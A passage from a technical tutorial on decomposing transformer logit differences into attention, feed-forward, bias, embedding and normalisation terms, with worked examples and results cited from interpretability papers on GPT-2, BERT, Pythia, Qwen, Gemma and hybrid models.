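| Keep with the sublayer | +1.2 | +0.9 | +0.3 | n/a | +2.4 |
| Give them a family | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | −0.1 | +2.4 |
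| Drop them | +1.8 | +0.4 | +0.3 | n/a | +2.5 |

In a single run, attention contributes 4.5 times as much as feed-forward under one policy and 1.3 times as much under another. Dropping the biases makes the sum wrong by only 0.1, which someone might mistake for rounding error.

Chen and colleagues' reason for dropping the bias terms is good when the quantity to explain is a change between two prompts. The bias vectors are the same in both runs, so their terms cancel except for any change in $\rho$. The reason is weaker for a single logit difference, because the bias terms contribute to its value.

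A bias family holds only the constants stored as parameters, so removing the biases doesn't remove everything that behaves like a constant. Chen and colleagues found that components in the first layer of GPT-2 Small get high credit whether or not the prompt contains the task under study, and suggest that these components act like a bias.

The policy also matters for comparisons with interventions. *Pretraining Curricula* also replaces a sublayer's output with its mean and measures the loss in accuracy. The mean includes any constant in the output, so this replacement leaves the biases in place. The paper's direct terms therefore include biases that its ablation doesn't test.

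It is safest to record each sublayer's constant separately. Readers can then add the constants to the attention and feed-forward totals or keep them separate, to match whichever method another study used.

### Parallel layers

In some models, including GPT-J, PaLM and the Pythia family, the attention and feed-forward blocks of a layer run side by side on the same stream:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{Attn}(x) + \text{FFN}(x).$$

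The attention and feed-forward outputs are still separate vectors, so each still belongs to its own family. *Causality for Natural Language Processing* (2025), for example, splits the logit difference between a counterfactual and a factual token in Pythia-6.9b into contributions from attention and feed-forward blocks. In that model, feed-forward blocks in the last layers contribute more towards the factual token.

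Parallel layers change how the terms are interpreted because, unlike in a standard layer, the feed-forward block doesn't receive the output of the same layer's attention. A late feed-forward term in Pythia therefore reflects attention from earlier layers only, and whatever attention writes in the final layer reaches the output without any feed-forward processing.

Parallel layers also complicate methods that score a block by the change from just before it to just after it. Li and colleagues score a feed-forward neuron by adding its output to the stream after attention. A parallel layer has no such intermediate state, so applying the method there requires choosing which block goes first, and the scores may depend on that choice, whereas direct logit terms don't require an order.

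### State-space and linear-attention layers

Hybrid models replace some or all of the softmax attention with methods that need less computation to pass information along the sequence. *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) studies two small hybrid models. In Qwen3.5-0.8B, 18 of the 24 layers use a form of linear attention called Gated DeltaNet and the other six use softmax attention. In Falcon-H1-0.5B, each of the 36 layers runs attention alongside Mamba-2, a state-space model, and adds the two outputs.

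A state-space layer keeps a running state $s$ and updates it at each token. In simplified form, with input $z_i$ and output $y_i$,

$$s_i = A_i s_{i-1} + B_i z_i, \qquad y_i = C_i s_i.$$

Substituting each state into the next gives

$$y_i = \sum_{j \le i} C_i\, A_i A_{i-1} \cdots A_{j+1}\, B_j\, z_j.$$

This is again a weighted sum over source positions, so the output of these layers can also be split by source token. The matrices $A$, $B$ and $C$ depend on the input, so the split works only if we hold them at their values from the actual run, as with attention weights. *Bridging Human and Model Attention* (2026), a study of vision models, describes the recurrence as linear under this condition. *Evaluating protein binding interfaces with PUMBA* (2025) reports that Ali and colleagues used a similar rewriting in 2024 to extract implicit attention matrices from Mamba. Unlike softmax weights,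 the implicit weights can be negative and need not sum to one, so a constant added to every input no longer contributes the same vector to the output on every prompt, and the argument about the value bias fails.

Some layers move information between positions without using softmax attention. A comparison of moving information with processing it in place should count their terms under attention. But in Qwen3.5-0.8B, three quarters of the layers contributing to that total would then have no softmax attention. Putting their terms in a separate family avoids mixing the two kinds of layer, and anyone who wants the broader total can add the two families together.

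Ablations by Borobia and colleagues show how easily the effects of attention and feed-forward terms get mixed. Removing the linear-attention layers from Qwen raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, from 7.6 to 268,337. Removing the softmax-attention layers raised it to 625. But the procedure skips whole layers, so each figure also includes the effect of removing their feed-forward blocks, 18 in the linear-attention case and six in the softmax case.

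Layer 0, a linear-attention layer, has a large effect of its own. When Borobia and colleagues removed six random layers in each of five trials, perplexity averaged 41,154, compared with 625 when they removed the six softmax layers. Almost all of that average comes from one trial in which layer 0 was among the layers removed and perplexity reached 204,370. The other four trials averaged 350, so when layer 0 was kept, removing random layers did less damage on average than removing the softmax layers.

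The comparison is cleaner in Falcon, because one path can be switched off in every layer while the feed-forward blocks keep running. Perplexity rose from 5.6 to 295 without the state-space path and to 17.7 without attention. The ratio between the two paths' direct terms could still differ from the ratio between these increases.

### Assigning each term

The assignments below keep biases and hybrid layers in separate families, since it is easier to combine totals later than to separate them.

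| Term | Family | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Head output, or its share from one source token | Attention | The head adds this vector to the stream |
| Queries, keys and their biases | No term | They only set the attention weights |
| Value bias and attention output bias | Bias, recorded by sublayer | Softmax weights sum to one, so the vector is constant |
| Neuron activation times output vector | Feed-forward | The block's output is the sum of these vectors |
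| Gate and feed-forward input bias | No separate term | They only affect the neuron's activation |
| Feed-forward output bias | Bias, recorded by sublayer | The block adds it on every prompt |
| Routed expert output times router weight | Feed-forward | This is what the expert adds after scaling |
| Shared expert output, with any weight | Feed-forward | It is one more expert in the same sum |
| Router scores | No term | They select and scale experts |
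| Outputs of a parallel layer | Attention and feed-forward separately | The blocks share an input but add separate vectors |
| State-space or linear-attention output | Separate family, next to attention | It moves information between positions without softmax |
| Token and position embeddings | Embedding | They start the stream before any sublayer runs |

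## Where normalisation goes

GPT-2 Small has 12 layers and 25 normalisation steps: one before each attention block, one before each feed-forward block and one before the unembedding. None of them has a term so far. Omitting the first 24 is easy to justify, because the output of the sublayer after each one already includes its effect. The last one acts on the final residual stream, and omitting it depends on a convention.

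### LayerNorm and RMSNorm

For a vector $x$ with $H$ entries, LayerNorm computes

$$\text{LN}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x - \mu}{\sigma} + \beta, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{H}\sum_k x_k, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k (x_k - \mu)^2 + \epsilon},$$

and RMSNorm computes

$$\text{RMSNorm}(x) = \gamma \odot \frac{x}{\rho}, \qquad \rho = \sqrt{\frac{1}{H}\sum_k x_k^2 + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\gamma$ is the learned gain, $\beta$ is the learned bias and $\epsilon$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. For the vector $(1, 2, 6)$, with all gains equal to 1 and no bias, LayerNorm subtracts the mean, 3, and divides by 2.16, which gives $(-0.93, -0.46, 1.39)$. RMSNorm divides by 3.70 and gives $(0.27, 0.54, 1.62)$.

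Most of layer normalisation causes no problem for attribution. Heimersheim (2024), in *You can remove GPT2's LayerNorm by fine-tuning*, points out that neighbouring layers can absorb the mean subtraction, the gain and the bias, which leaves only the division. LayerNorm and RMSNorm are then the same, because the standard deviation of a vector with mean zero is its root mean square.

The division is harder to handle because the divisor depends on every entry. If one component writes a longer vector, the divisor usually grows, which shrinks the contributions of all the other components.

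### Before a sublayer

In a pre-norm model, a sublayer adds $F(\text{Norm}(x))$ to the residual stream. The normalised vector is never added to the stream, so it has no term. The sublayer's output already includes the effects of the gain, bias and divisor on its input, so a separate term would count them twice.

These steps still affect how the model works. A component that writes a very long vector reduces the share of everything else in the input to each later sublayer. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues, 2025) gives this as one reason why components are hard to study separately, because each one affects almost every later component through the divisor. A list of direct terms doesn't show this influence or the effects of queries and keys.

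To see it, we have to split the sublayer's input rather than its output. Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026), in *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, do this for the first layer of a small image model. They trained it on rows of ten pixels containing one or two numbered objects, with captions that name the objects and, if there are two, give their order, to find out how attention distinguishes left from right. In the first layer, the stream at each position is just a token embedding $E$ plus a position embedding $P$, so

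$$\text{LN}(E + P) = \frac{\gamma \odot \hat{E}}{\sigma} + \frac{\gamma \odot \hat{P}}{\sigma} + \beta,$$

where the hats mean that each embedding has had its own mean subtracted. An attention score multiplies a query-side vector by a key-side vector. With a token part, a position part and a bias part on each side, the main part of the score becomes a sum of nine terms.

Yamamoto and colleagues first studied models with no normalisation and no feed-forward blocks, where there are only four terms. The term that combines the query's token part with the key's position part sloped across the image, so a head attended more to whichever object was further to one side. When they set this term to zero, accuracy on unseen pairs of objects fell from 82% to 55%. A model that identifies the two objects but not their order would get 50%.

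In a larger model with LayerNorm, the same slope appeared in all three terms that have the position part on the key side, including one whose query side is only the bias $\beta$. A normalisation constant that has no term in any logit may therefore help determine where a head attends. The evidence is weaker than in the simpler models, because Yamamoto and colleagues leave thorough validation of the nine-term version to later work.

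They call the split approximate because $\sigma$ depends on both embeddings. The sum is exact, but treating the token part as a property of the token alone is approximate, because the same token has a smaller token part at a position whose embedding increases $\sigma$. They also leave open how to treat deeper layers, where the stream also contains the outputs of earlier sublayers. The same algebra works there if the divisor is frozen, and Kamath and colleagues rely on it to split attention scores into pairs of features. The number of pairs makes this difficult, since a head in the last layer of Qwen3-4B has more than a thousand earlier components on each side, which makes over a million pairs for a single score.

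### On a sublayer's output

Google's Gemma 3 models normalise a sublayer's output as well as its input:

$$x_{\text{next}} = x + \text{Norm}_{\text{out}}\big(F(\text{Norm}_{\text{in}}(x))\big).$$

The residual stream receives the output of the second normalisation, so the component term has to use that vector. Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, follow this rule when they examine which words individual heads and neurons promote. They multiply each head's vector by the output normalisation's learned gains and divide by the scale of the full attention output. For neurons, they do the same with the scale of the full feed-forward output.

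The scale must be the root mean square of the whole block's output, because the model divided by that number. Suppose a block has two heads that write $(4, 4)$ and $(3, -3)$, all gains are 1, and the direction of interest is again $w = (2, -1)$. The block's output is $(7, 1)$, with a root mean square of 5, so the block adds $(1.4, 0.2)$ to the stream. The dot product of that vector with $w$ is 2.6. The table shows three ways to split this total between the heads, before the final divisor.

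| Scaling of the heads | Head 1 | Head 2 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both divided by the block's 5 | 0.8 | 1.8 | 2.6 |
| Each divided by its own root mean square, 4 and 3 | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| No scaling | 4 | 9 | 13 |

Only the first row adds up to what the block contributed.

Omitting this step would change the family totals relative to one another as well as their overall size, because each block has its own divisor and gains, and the embedding doesn't go through any of them. If the root mean square is 5 for one layer's attention output and 0.5 for its feed-forward output, leaving out the divisors makes the attention term five times too large and the feed-forward term half its correct size.

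Hybrid models need the same care. The linear-attention layers of Qwen3.5-9B, for example, contain their own normalisation. When Yoon and colleagues isolate what one group of prompt tokens contributed to such a layer, they divide the group's share by the scale of the full output rather than normalising it separately.

Post-norm models are more complicated because each normalisation between an early component and the output multiplies that component's vector by another factor. The split of BERT has to include all of these factors.

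### Before the unembedding

The final normalisation acts on the finished stream, so all the terms share its divisor. The earlier derivation covered RMSNorm. For LayerNorm, write $\hat{c}$ for a component's vector after subtracting its own mean. The result is

$$\text{logit}(y) - \text{logit}(y') = \sum_c \frac{w \cdot \hat{c}}{\sigma} + (u_y - u_{y'}) \cdot \beta.$$

Every piece on the right except the last belongs to some component. With a frozen divisor, the normalisation family therefore contains a single number, the contribution of the final bias $\beta$, and in a model with RMSNorm it is empty. If a library folds $\beta$ into the output step, $\beta$ becomes a bias of the unembedding, and a list of terms will probably show its contribution in the bias family instead.

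Normalisation can affect the output even when its family is empty. In the small example with vectors $(1, 0)$, $(2, 1)$ and $(0, 3)$, the dot products with $w$ before the division are 2, 3 and −3. They add up to 2, but the logit difference is 0.566. We could report those three numbers as the component terms and assign the remaining −1.434 to normalisation. This list is also complete, so completeness gives no reason to prefer one list over the other.

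There is a good reason to prefer the shared divisor, though. If every component wrote a vector twice as long, the final normalisation would cancel the change and the logit difference would still be 0.566. The terms with the shared divisor would also stay the same. In the alternative list, the component terms would double to 4, 6 and −6, and the normalisation term would go from −1.434 to −3.434, although nothing about the prediction had changed. The size of that term mostly reflects the length of the stream, which has no effect on the output by itself. (Methods that split a probability step by step, which a later section describes, can give the final normalisation a term of its own.)

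### What the frozen divisor leaves out

The shared divisor gives an exact account of what happened in one run. It is less reliable for predicting what would happen if a component were removed, even for the direct effect alone, with every other component's output held fixed.

Suppose the feed-forward block in the small example had written nothing. Its term is −0.849, so dropping it from the sum predicts a logit difference of 1.414. But the stream would then be $(3, 1)$ instead of $(3, 4)$, and its root mean square would fall from 3.536 to 2.236. Its dot product with $w$ would be 5, and dividing by 2.236 gives (by coincidence) 2.236 again, so the true logit difference would be well above the prediction. The feed-forward block directly lowered the logit difference in favour of "France", and it also lengthened the stream, which reduced what the other two components contributed.

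The table compares each component's term with its direct effect, which is the actual logit difference minus the one we get after removing that component and recomputing the divisor.

| Component | Term with frozen divisor | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding | +0.566 | +0.566 |
| Attention | +0.849 | +1.013 |
| Feed-forward | −0.849 | −1.670 |
| Sum | +0.566 | −0.09 |

The direct effects are correct as measures of removal, but their sum doesn't equal the logit difference or even have the right sign, so they can't be used to divide the output among the components.

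The gap between the two columns has a simple form. If $\rho$ is the actual divisor and $\rho_{-c}$ is the divisor without component $c$, then

$$\text{direct effect} - \text{term} = w \cdot (x - c)\left(\frac{1}{\rho} - \frac{1}{\rho_{-c}}\right).$$

The term is accurate if removing the component hardly changes the length of the stream, or if the other components nearly cancel along $w$. The embedding's two numbers match because the attention and feed-forward contributions, 3 and −3, cancel.

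Baroni and colleagues measured this gap for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, on 1,000 text sequences of 512 tokens. Researchers often use the frozen term as a stand-in for the direct effect, but the error was large. On average, the two differed by 49% of the average size of a direct effect, with a 95% interval from 30% to 66%.

The figure may not carry over to logit differences, because it concerns the single logit of the correct next token. By the formula above, the error is proportional to what the remaining components contribute to the chosen quantity. For a single logit, that contribution includes shifts that are equal across all logits, which can greatly change the measured error but cancel in a logit difference. The measurement also covers only attention heads in a small model from 2019. It still shows that the error should not be assumed small without checking. The check takes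 little compute and consists of subtracting the component's vector from the recorded final stream, applying the final normalisation again, and comparing the results.

The change in the divisor also affects full ablation experiments, where it can partly make up for a lost component.

### Comparing two prompts

A frozen divisor is constant within one run but can differ between runs, so the same vector can get different terms on different prompts. Suppose that on a second prompt the embedding and the attention block write what they wrote in the small example, and the feed-forward block writes nothing. The attention term is $3/3.536 = 0.849$ on the first prompt and $3/2.236 = 1.342$ on the second. Someone comparing the two might conclude that attention supports "France" more strongly on the second prompt, even though its output was identical.

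One remedy is to use the same divisor for both prompts. Yoon and colleagues compare each component's score on a question such as "What is the capital of India?" with its score on the negated question, "What is not the capital of India?", and use the final normalisation scale from the original question for both. Any difference between the two scores then comes from what the component wrote. But the terms for the second prompt no longer add up to that prompt's logits. In the example, they would add up to 1.414, while the model's actual logit difference is 2.236.

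The total change can still be accounted for if the divisor gets a term of its own. Writing $x_1$ and $x_2$ for the two streams and $\rho_1$ and $\rho_2$ for their divisors,

$$\frac{w \cdot x_2}{\rho_2} - \frac{w \cdot x_1}{\rho_1} = \frac{w \cdot (x_2 - x_1)}{\rho_1} + w \cdot x_2\left(\frac{1}{\rho_2} - \frac{1}{\rho_1}\right).$$

In the example, the logit difference rises by 1.670 between the prompts, with 0.849 coming from the missing feed-forward vector and 0.822 from the smaller divisor. The normalisation family is empty for either prompt alone, but it accounts for nearly half of the difference between them. A study that uses one shared divisor and reports only changes in component terms should therefore include the contribution from the change in divisor.

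The piece is probably often smaller than it is here. Heimersheim reports that the standard deviation of GPT-2's residual stream varies little between runs, except at the first position and at the end-of-text token. Baroni and colleagues found that the vector at the first position in GPT-2 Medium is close to ten times as long as those at other positions. Reusing a divisor across positions is therefore especially risky if one of them is the first.

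### Why gradient times input fails

Gradient times input is an attribution method that takes little compute and doesn't require a list of divisors. It multiplies each input by the derivative of the output with respect to that input. For a component that wrote a vector $c$, the score is the dot product of $c$ with the gradient. If the output is a linear function of the inputs with no constant term, the scores add up to the output exactly.

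Normalisation breaks this property. Leave out the small constant $\epsilon$, and multiplying the whole stream by any positive number makes no difference to the normalised vector. Euler's theorem on homogeneous functions then determines the total. It applies to any smooth function for which $f(kx) = k^n f(x)$ for every positive $k$, and it gives

$$\sum_i x_i \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} = n f(x).$$

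A linear function has $n = 1$, so the scores add up to the output. A logit difference after RMSNorm has $n = 0$, so the scores add up to zero whatever the logit difference is. (The same holds for LayerNorm, apart from the contribution of its bias, which is a constant with no gradient.)

Working out the gradient for RMSNorm shows where the total goes. The score of a component is

$$c \cdot \nabla f = \frac{w \cdot c}{\rho} - \frac{(w \cdot x)(c \cdot x)}{H\rho^3}.$$

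The first part is the usual component term. The second part is the component's effect on the divisor. The second parts of all components add up to $(w \cdot x)/\rho$, the entire logit difference. In the small example, the scores are +0.498 for the embedding, +0.622 for attention and −1.120 for feed-forward.

These scores are correct as derivatives, but they aren't shares of 0.566. They sum to zero because the output would stay the same if every component wrote a vector 1% longer.

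Ali, Schnake and colleagues (2022), in *XAI for Transformers*, worked out what happens when $\epsilon$ is present. If $R(x_i)$ is the score of an entry before LayerNorm and $R(y_j)$ the score of an entry after it, then

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = \left(1 - \frac{\text{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \text{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_j R(y_j).$$

The result covers centring and division, without the gain and bias. With a variance of 1 and an $\epsilon$ of 0.00001, about one part in 100,000 of the total passes through the normalisation. Ali and colleagues call this "relevance collapse". In a pre-norm model, some credit can bypass the earlier normalisations along the residual connections, but all of it has to pass through the final normalisation.

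Their repair is to hold the divisor fixed while computing the gradient. In code, this takes one call to `detach()`, which makes the software treat a computed number as a constant. The normalisation then becomes linear, and gradient times input conserves the total again. For the final RMSNorm, the gradient with a fixed divisor is $w/\rho$, so the score of a component $c$ is $w \cdot c/\rho$. This is exactly the component's direct logit attribution when that is also computed with a fixed divisor.

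The rule has since become common. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) compares several methods for splitting a logit in BERT, GPT-2 and Llama 3. The two main families it covers, ALTI-Logit and layer-wise relevance propagation, both treat the divisor as a constant. ALTI-Logit adds up the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks, while layer-wise relevance propagation passes credit backwards one layer at a time. Arras and colleagues extended ALTI-Logit to the RMSNorm in Llama models, but not to BERT, because the post-norm layout would have required a substantial redesign.

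They also describe a way to check the code for errors. In relevance propagation, biases absorb part of the relevance, so the input tokens' scores add up to less or more than the logit. If every bias is set to zero, including those in LayerNorm, the scores should add up to the altered model's logit. If they don't, the code has an error.

### GPT-2 without LayerNorm

One way to avoid the problems caused by the divisor is to study a model without one. Heimersheim made such a model from GPT-2 Small by replacing each measured standard deviation with a fixed average. This changes what the model computes, whereas freezing the divisor for attribution uses the value from the actual run and leaves the output unchanged. When Heimersheim replaced all the divisors at once, the model broke and further training couldn't repair it. When he replaced them one at a time and trained the model a little after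 each step, it recovered. The process took about 500 million tokens of text and two hours on one GPU. The resulting model had a loss of 3.00 on web text, compared with 2.97 for a copy that had the same training but kept LayerNorm.

Baroni and colleagues extended the procedure to all four sizes of GPT-2, up to 1.5 billion parameters. On a filtered set of texts, removing LayerNorm increased the loss by 0.03 to 0.10 relative to the best version that kept it, and longer training didn't close the gap.

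Removing LayerNorm eliminates the error in direct logit attribution. The error for GPT-2 Small's heads fell from 49% to 0.00% in the version without LayerNorm, but was 58% in a copy that had the same amount of training and kept LayerNorm. The zero follows from the algebra, because a constant divisor is the same in the runs with and without a component. The comparison confirms that the error in the original model came from the divisor, and that the additional training didn't remove it.

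Removing LayerNorm doesn't necessarily improve other attribution methods. Baroni and colleagues also tested attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing an internal vector with one from another prompt. On 480 prompts, the estimates were no more accurate without LayerNorm. Removing the divisor makes the last step of the model linear, but the attention patterns and feed-forward activations between an early component and the output are as nonlinear as before.

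Freezing the divisor in an ordinary model may hide something important. Heimersheim argues that it probably doesn't, since a model can adapt so easily to having no LayerNorm. But the adapted model may have lost whatever the original did with its divisor, and there is at least one known case of this. GPT-2 Medium has a few "confidence neurons" in its last feed-forward block. They write long vectors that affect all logits about equally, so their terms in any logit difference are close to zero and their influence comes through the divisor instead.

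In the small example, suppose we add a component that writes $(1, 2)$. Its dot product with $w$ is zero, so its term is zero. But the stream becomes $(4, 6)$, the divisor rises from 3.536 to 5.099, and the logit difference shrinks from 0.566 to 0.392. The component has brought the odds between "France" and "Italy" closer to even, although its own term is zero.

Baroni and colleagues replaced the activations of three such neurons with their averages, one neuron at a time. In the original GPT-2 Medium, the loss changed each time. The changes were smaller in the copy trained further with LayerNorm intact, and they disappeared in the model without LayerNorm. That model was also overconfident; its predictions had an average entropy of 2.53, compared with 2.86 for the original. Baroni and colleagues suspect that the inactive neurons explain only part of the overconfidence.

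## Four things called the residual term

Tables of component scores often have a row labelled "residual", which can refer to four different quantities. Adding the wrong one to the other terms gives a total that doesn't match the output. The table shows all four for the small example in which the embedding is $(1, 0)$, attention writes $(2, 1)$, the feed-forward block writes $(0, 3)$ and the logit difference is 0.566.

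| Quantity | In the small example | Can it join the sum? |
|---|---|---|
| The embedding, carried to the end | +0.566 | Yes |
| The skip connection's share at the attention block | 31% of the combined vector length | No |
| The stream's state after attention | +1.414 | Only in place of the terms it contains |
| The remainder that the other terms leave unassigned | 0 | Yes, as a separate entry |

### The embedding, carried to the end

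In a pre-norm model, the embedding reaches the final stream unchanged, so it has an ordinary component term, $w \cdot e/\rho$. (In BERT, every normalisation along the way rescales it, so the input term needs extra factors.)

"Embedding" is a clearer label than "residual" for this vector. "Residual" makes some sense, since the vector travels to the output along the residual connections alone, but every other component's vector also travels along them from the layer where the component added it. The connections only copy the stream, so none of the 72 in a model with 36 standard layers needs its own term.

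### The skip connection at one layer

The residual connection around a single sublayer, or skip connection, carries the sublayer's input past it. At an attention block, we can compare this input with what attention brings in from other tokens. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2021), in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*, did this for BERT and RoBERTa, two post-norm models that learn to fill in hidden words. They write the output of an attention block at position $i$ as

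$$\text{out}_i = \sum_{j \neq i} g(c_{ij}) + g(c_{ii} + x_i) + \beta,$$

where $x_i$ is the block's input at that position and $c_{ij}$ is what all the heads together bring from position $j$. The function $g$ centres a vector, divides it by the standard deviation that the model used, and applies the gain. The first part mixes in context. The second part preserves what was already at position $i$, through the skip connection and through attention to the position itself. The context-mixing ratio compares their lengths and ignores the bias $\beta$:

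$$r_i = \frac{\big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} g(c_{ij}) \big\rVert}{\big\lVert \sum_{j \neq i} g(c_{ij}) \big\rVert + \big\lVert g(c_{ii} + x_i) \big\rVert}.$$

Kobayashi and colleagues computed the ratio for 32 models on text from Wikipedia and three other datasets. The models were five sizes of BERT, 25 copies of BERT-base trained from different random seeds, and two sizes of RoBERTa. The table gives the Wikipedia average and four other measures of the same thing.

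| What the measure includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Lengths of the vectors that attention moves | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights, with half the total set aside for the skip connection | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Vector lengths, with the actual skip connection | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, after normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Most of the drop comes from counting the skip connection at its actual size. Individual values range from 1.3% to 61.3% across the tokens and layers of BERT-base. Smaller models mix more at each layer, with an average of 37% in the smallest BERT and 15% in BERT-large.

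These percentages can't be included in a sum of component terms because lengths, unlike dot products, don't add up. In the small example, the embedding has length 1 and the attention vector has length 2.236, but their sum has length 3.162, not 3.236. Lengths also don't reflect direction. If everything that attention wrote in this example came from other tokens, attention would have 69% of the total of the two lengths, but it supplies only 60% of what the two vectors add to the logit difference.

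Attention can contribute substantially overall even if the ratio is low at each layer. After the first layer, $x_i$ includes context added by earlier attention blocks, and the ratio counts all of it as preserved. Suppose each of BERT-base's 12 layers replaces 18.8% of the vector with context. The share that has stayed at its original position throughout is then $0.812^{12}$, or about 8%. This rough estimate multiplies averages and, like Kobayashi and colleagues' analysis, leaves out the feed-forward blocks, but it shows how small changes can accumulate across layers.

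Attention rollout does this kind of multiplication for whole attention maps. Abnar and Zuidema proposed it in 2020 to trace which input tokens influence the final vectors. At each layer, it averages the attention weights over heads into a matrix $A$ and forms $0.5A + 0.5I$, where the identity matrix $I$ represents the skip connection, through which each token keeps its own content. It then multiplies the result by the matrix from the layers below. The equal weights are an assumption, and attention's measured share, given above, is much lower.

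Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2022), in *GlobEnc*, replaced the assumed half-and-half split with measured values and included the normalisation after the feed-forward block. They compared each method's ranking of input tokens with a gradient-based ranking, in BERT models trained for three classification tasks. When they started from vector lengths, the fixed half-and-half rule gave average correlations between 0.48 and 0.55. Measuring the skip connection raised them to between 0.66 and 0.75, and the full GlobEnc method reached between 0.72 and 0.78. But including only the first of a layer's two normalisations lowered the correlations to between −0.21 and 0.08, so describing one block more completely can make the results for the whole model worse.

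Agreement with gradients is weak evidence of correctness, because gradient scores have problems too. GlobEnc also leaves out the feed-forward blocks' output, except for its effect on the divisor. Later methods have moved away from multiplying ratios. *NormXLogit* (Abbasi, Modarres and Pilehvar, 2024) describes one such method, DecompX, which approximates the feed-forward activation function and carries the separate vectors through all the layers.

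### The state of the stream at some depth

Some studies score the whole residual stream after each layer alongside attention and feed-forward outputs. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) did this to study how a version of Qwen3-4B chooses between a smaller reward soon and a larger one later. They used attribution patching to estimate how much each recorded vector affected the choice.

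The largest scores for the stream were about 300 to 500, and the paper describes those for attention and feed-forward as an order of magnitude smaller. The gap is narrower in the paper's layer-by-layer plot, where the stream peaks at about 150 to 170 and attention at about 55 to 65. Rios-Sialer and colleagues attribute the stream's higher scores to its "cumulative nature". This seems right. The stream's score at a given layer covers everything that earlier components wrote, so the stream isn't a third kind of component that matters more than the other two.

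Adding such scores to the others counts the same contributions repeatedly. In the small example, the stream's states have terms of 0.566 before attention, 1.414 after attention and 0.566 at the end. Those three add up to 2.546, which includes the embedding three times, attention twice and the feed-forward block once. Adding the component terms as well gives 3.11, more than five times the actual logit difference. The error also favours early components, because more of the later states contain them. (Methods that pass credit backwards can make a similar mistake by counting the same credit at successive layers.)

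The patching experiments by Rios-Sialer and colleagues show the same overlap. They replaced the stream's state after one layer with the state from the original prompt and measured how much of the original answer came back. Recovery rose steeply from layer 20, was nearly complete by layer 24, and stayed at that level in later layers. The recoveries from layers 24 to 35 would therefore add up to almost twelve times a full recovery.

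A state can be included in a sum if it replaces all the components already added into it. In the small example, the state after attention and the feed-forward term add up to $1.414 - 0.849 = 0.566$, with rounding. For a large model, this is a convenient way to summarise the first 20 layers in one number and list the later components separately. It is also valid to subtract the state before a layer from the state after it, as Rios-Sialer and colleagues do in a separate analysis. In a standard pre-norm layer, the difference is the sum of the attention and feed-forward outputs, so it can replace those two entries but not be listed alongside them.

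### The remainder that a decomposition can't assign

"Residual" can also have its statistical meaning, the part that an explanation doesn't account for. A direct decomposition of a recorded run leaves almost no residual beyond rounding error. Methods that replace part of the model with something more readable usually leave a larger one.

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) built attribution graphs for Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small 18-layer model. It replaced the feed-forward blocks with a cross-layer transcoder. Each transcoder feature reads the stream at one layer and can write to the feed-forward outputs of that layer and all later ones. The transcoder reproduces those outputs imperfectly. With the largest transcoder for each model, the normalised error was about 11.5% in the small model and 21.7% in Haiku.

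For any one prompt, *error nodes* add the missing part back, so the graph reproduces the model's logits exactly. An error node has connections to later nodes but none from earlier ones, so the graph shows how it affects the answer but not what produced it. For one prompt, a request for malware with scrambled spelling, almost all the nodes at the scrambled words were error nodes, which made it impossible to trace what led to the refusal.

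The reconstruction errors above measure vectors, not a share of the output. Ameisen and colleagues also report two scores based on influence within the graph. To compute influence, they make all connection strengths positive, scale the inputs to each node so that they sum to one, and add up the strengths of all paths to the output. The replacement score is the share of influence that starts from the prompt's embeddings. It was 61% in one example graph, and the other 39% came from error nodes. The completeness score is more lenient because it gives partial credit to nodes whose inputs are mostly explained, and it was 80% for the same graph. With a separate transcoder for each layer, the replacement score on that prompt was 37% and the completeness score was 78%.

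The 39% and 20% figures measure influence, which has no sign, so they are not the error nodes' share of the logit. If one error node raises the logit by 1 and another lowers it by 1, their total contribution is zero, but both count as influence. To get the remainder in logits, we would add up the signed connections from error nodes to the output.

The size of the remainder also depends on how much of the graph a researcher keeps. On another prompt, light pruning left 236 nodes and gave a completeness score of 0.87, while the default pruning left 55 nodes and gave a score of 0.70. Ameisen and colleagues count the removed nodes as errors, even though the transcoder had found features for many of them.

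In a direct decomposition, the feed-forward total doesn't need a remainder, because the features and errors together add up to the blocks' output. Only the division of that total into features is incomplete. In an attribution graph, attention heads have no nodes of their own, so a connection from an error node to the output can include content that heads copied from another position. The graph therefore doesn't provide an attention total, and its error total can include credit that a direct decomposition would give to attention.

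### Attention Residuals: a sum with learned weights

So far, the stream has added every output with a weight of one. In pre-norm models, the stream tends to grow with depth, so each layer's share of it shrinks. According to *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026), the developers of the Kimi models call this dilution. Their alternative, Attention Residuals, gives each sublayer a weighted average of earlier outputs. In the notation of *Depth Memory* (2026), slightly simplified, the input to sublayer $\ell$ is

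$$a_\ell = \sum_{i=0}^{\ell-1} \alpha_{\ell i}\, v_i, \qquad \alpha_{\ell i} = \frac{\exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_i)\big)}{\sum_{j=0}^{\ell-1} \exp\big(q_\ell \cdot \text{RMSNorm}(v_j)\big)},$$

where $v_0$ is the embedding, $v_i$ is the output of sublayer $i$, and $q_\ell$ is a vector learned for sublayer $\ell$. The weights sum to one and can differ from token to token.

Keeping every earlier output takes a lot of memory, so a version called Block Attention Residuals adds up the outputs within each block of neighbouring sublayers and applies the weights to those sums. *AliceAI-Foundation-80B-A3B-Base* (2026) describes a large language model that uses this version with eight sublayers, or four standard layers, in each block.

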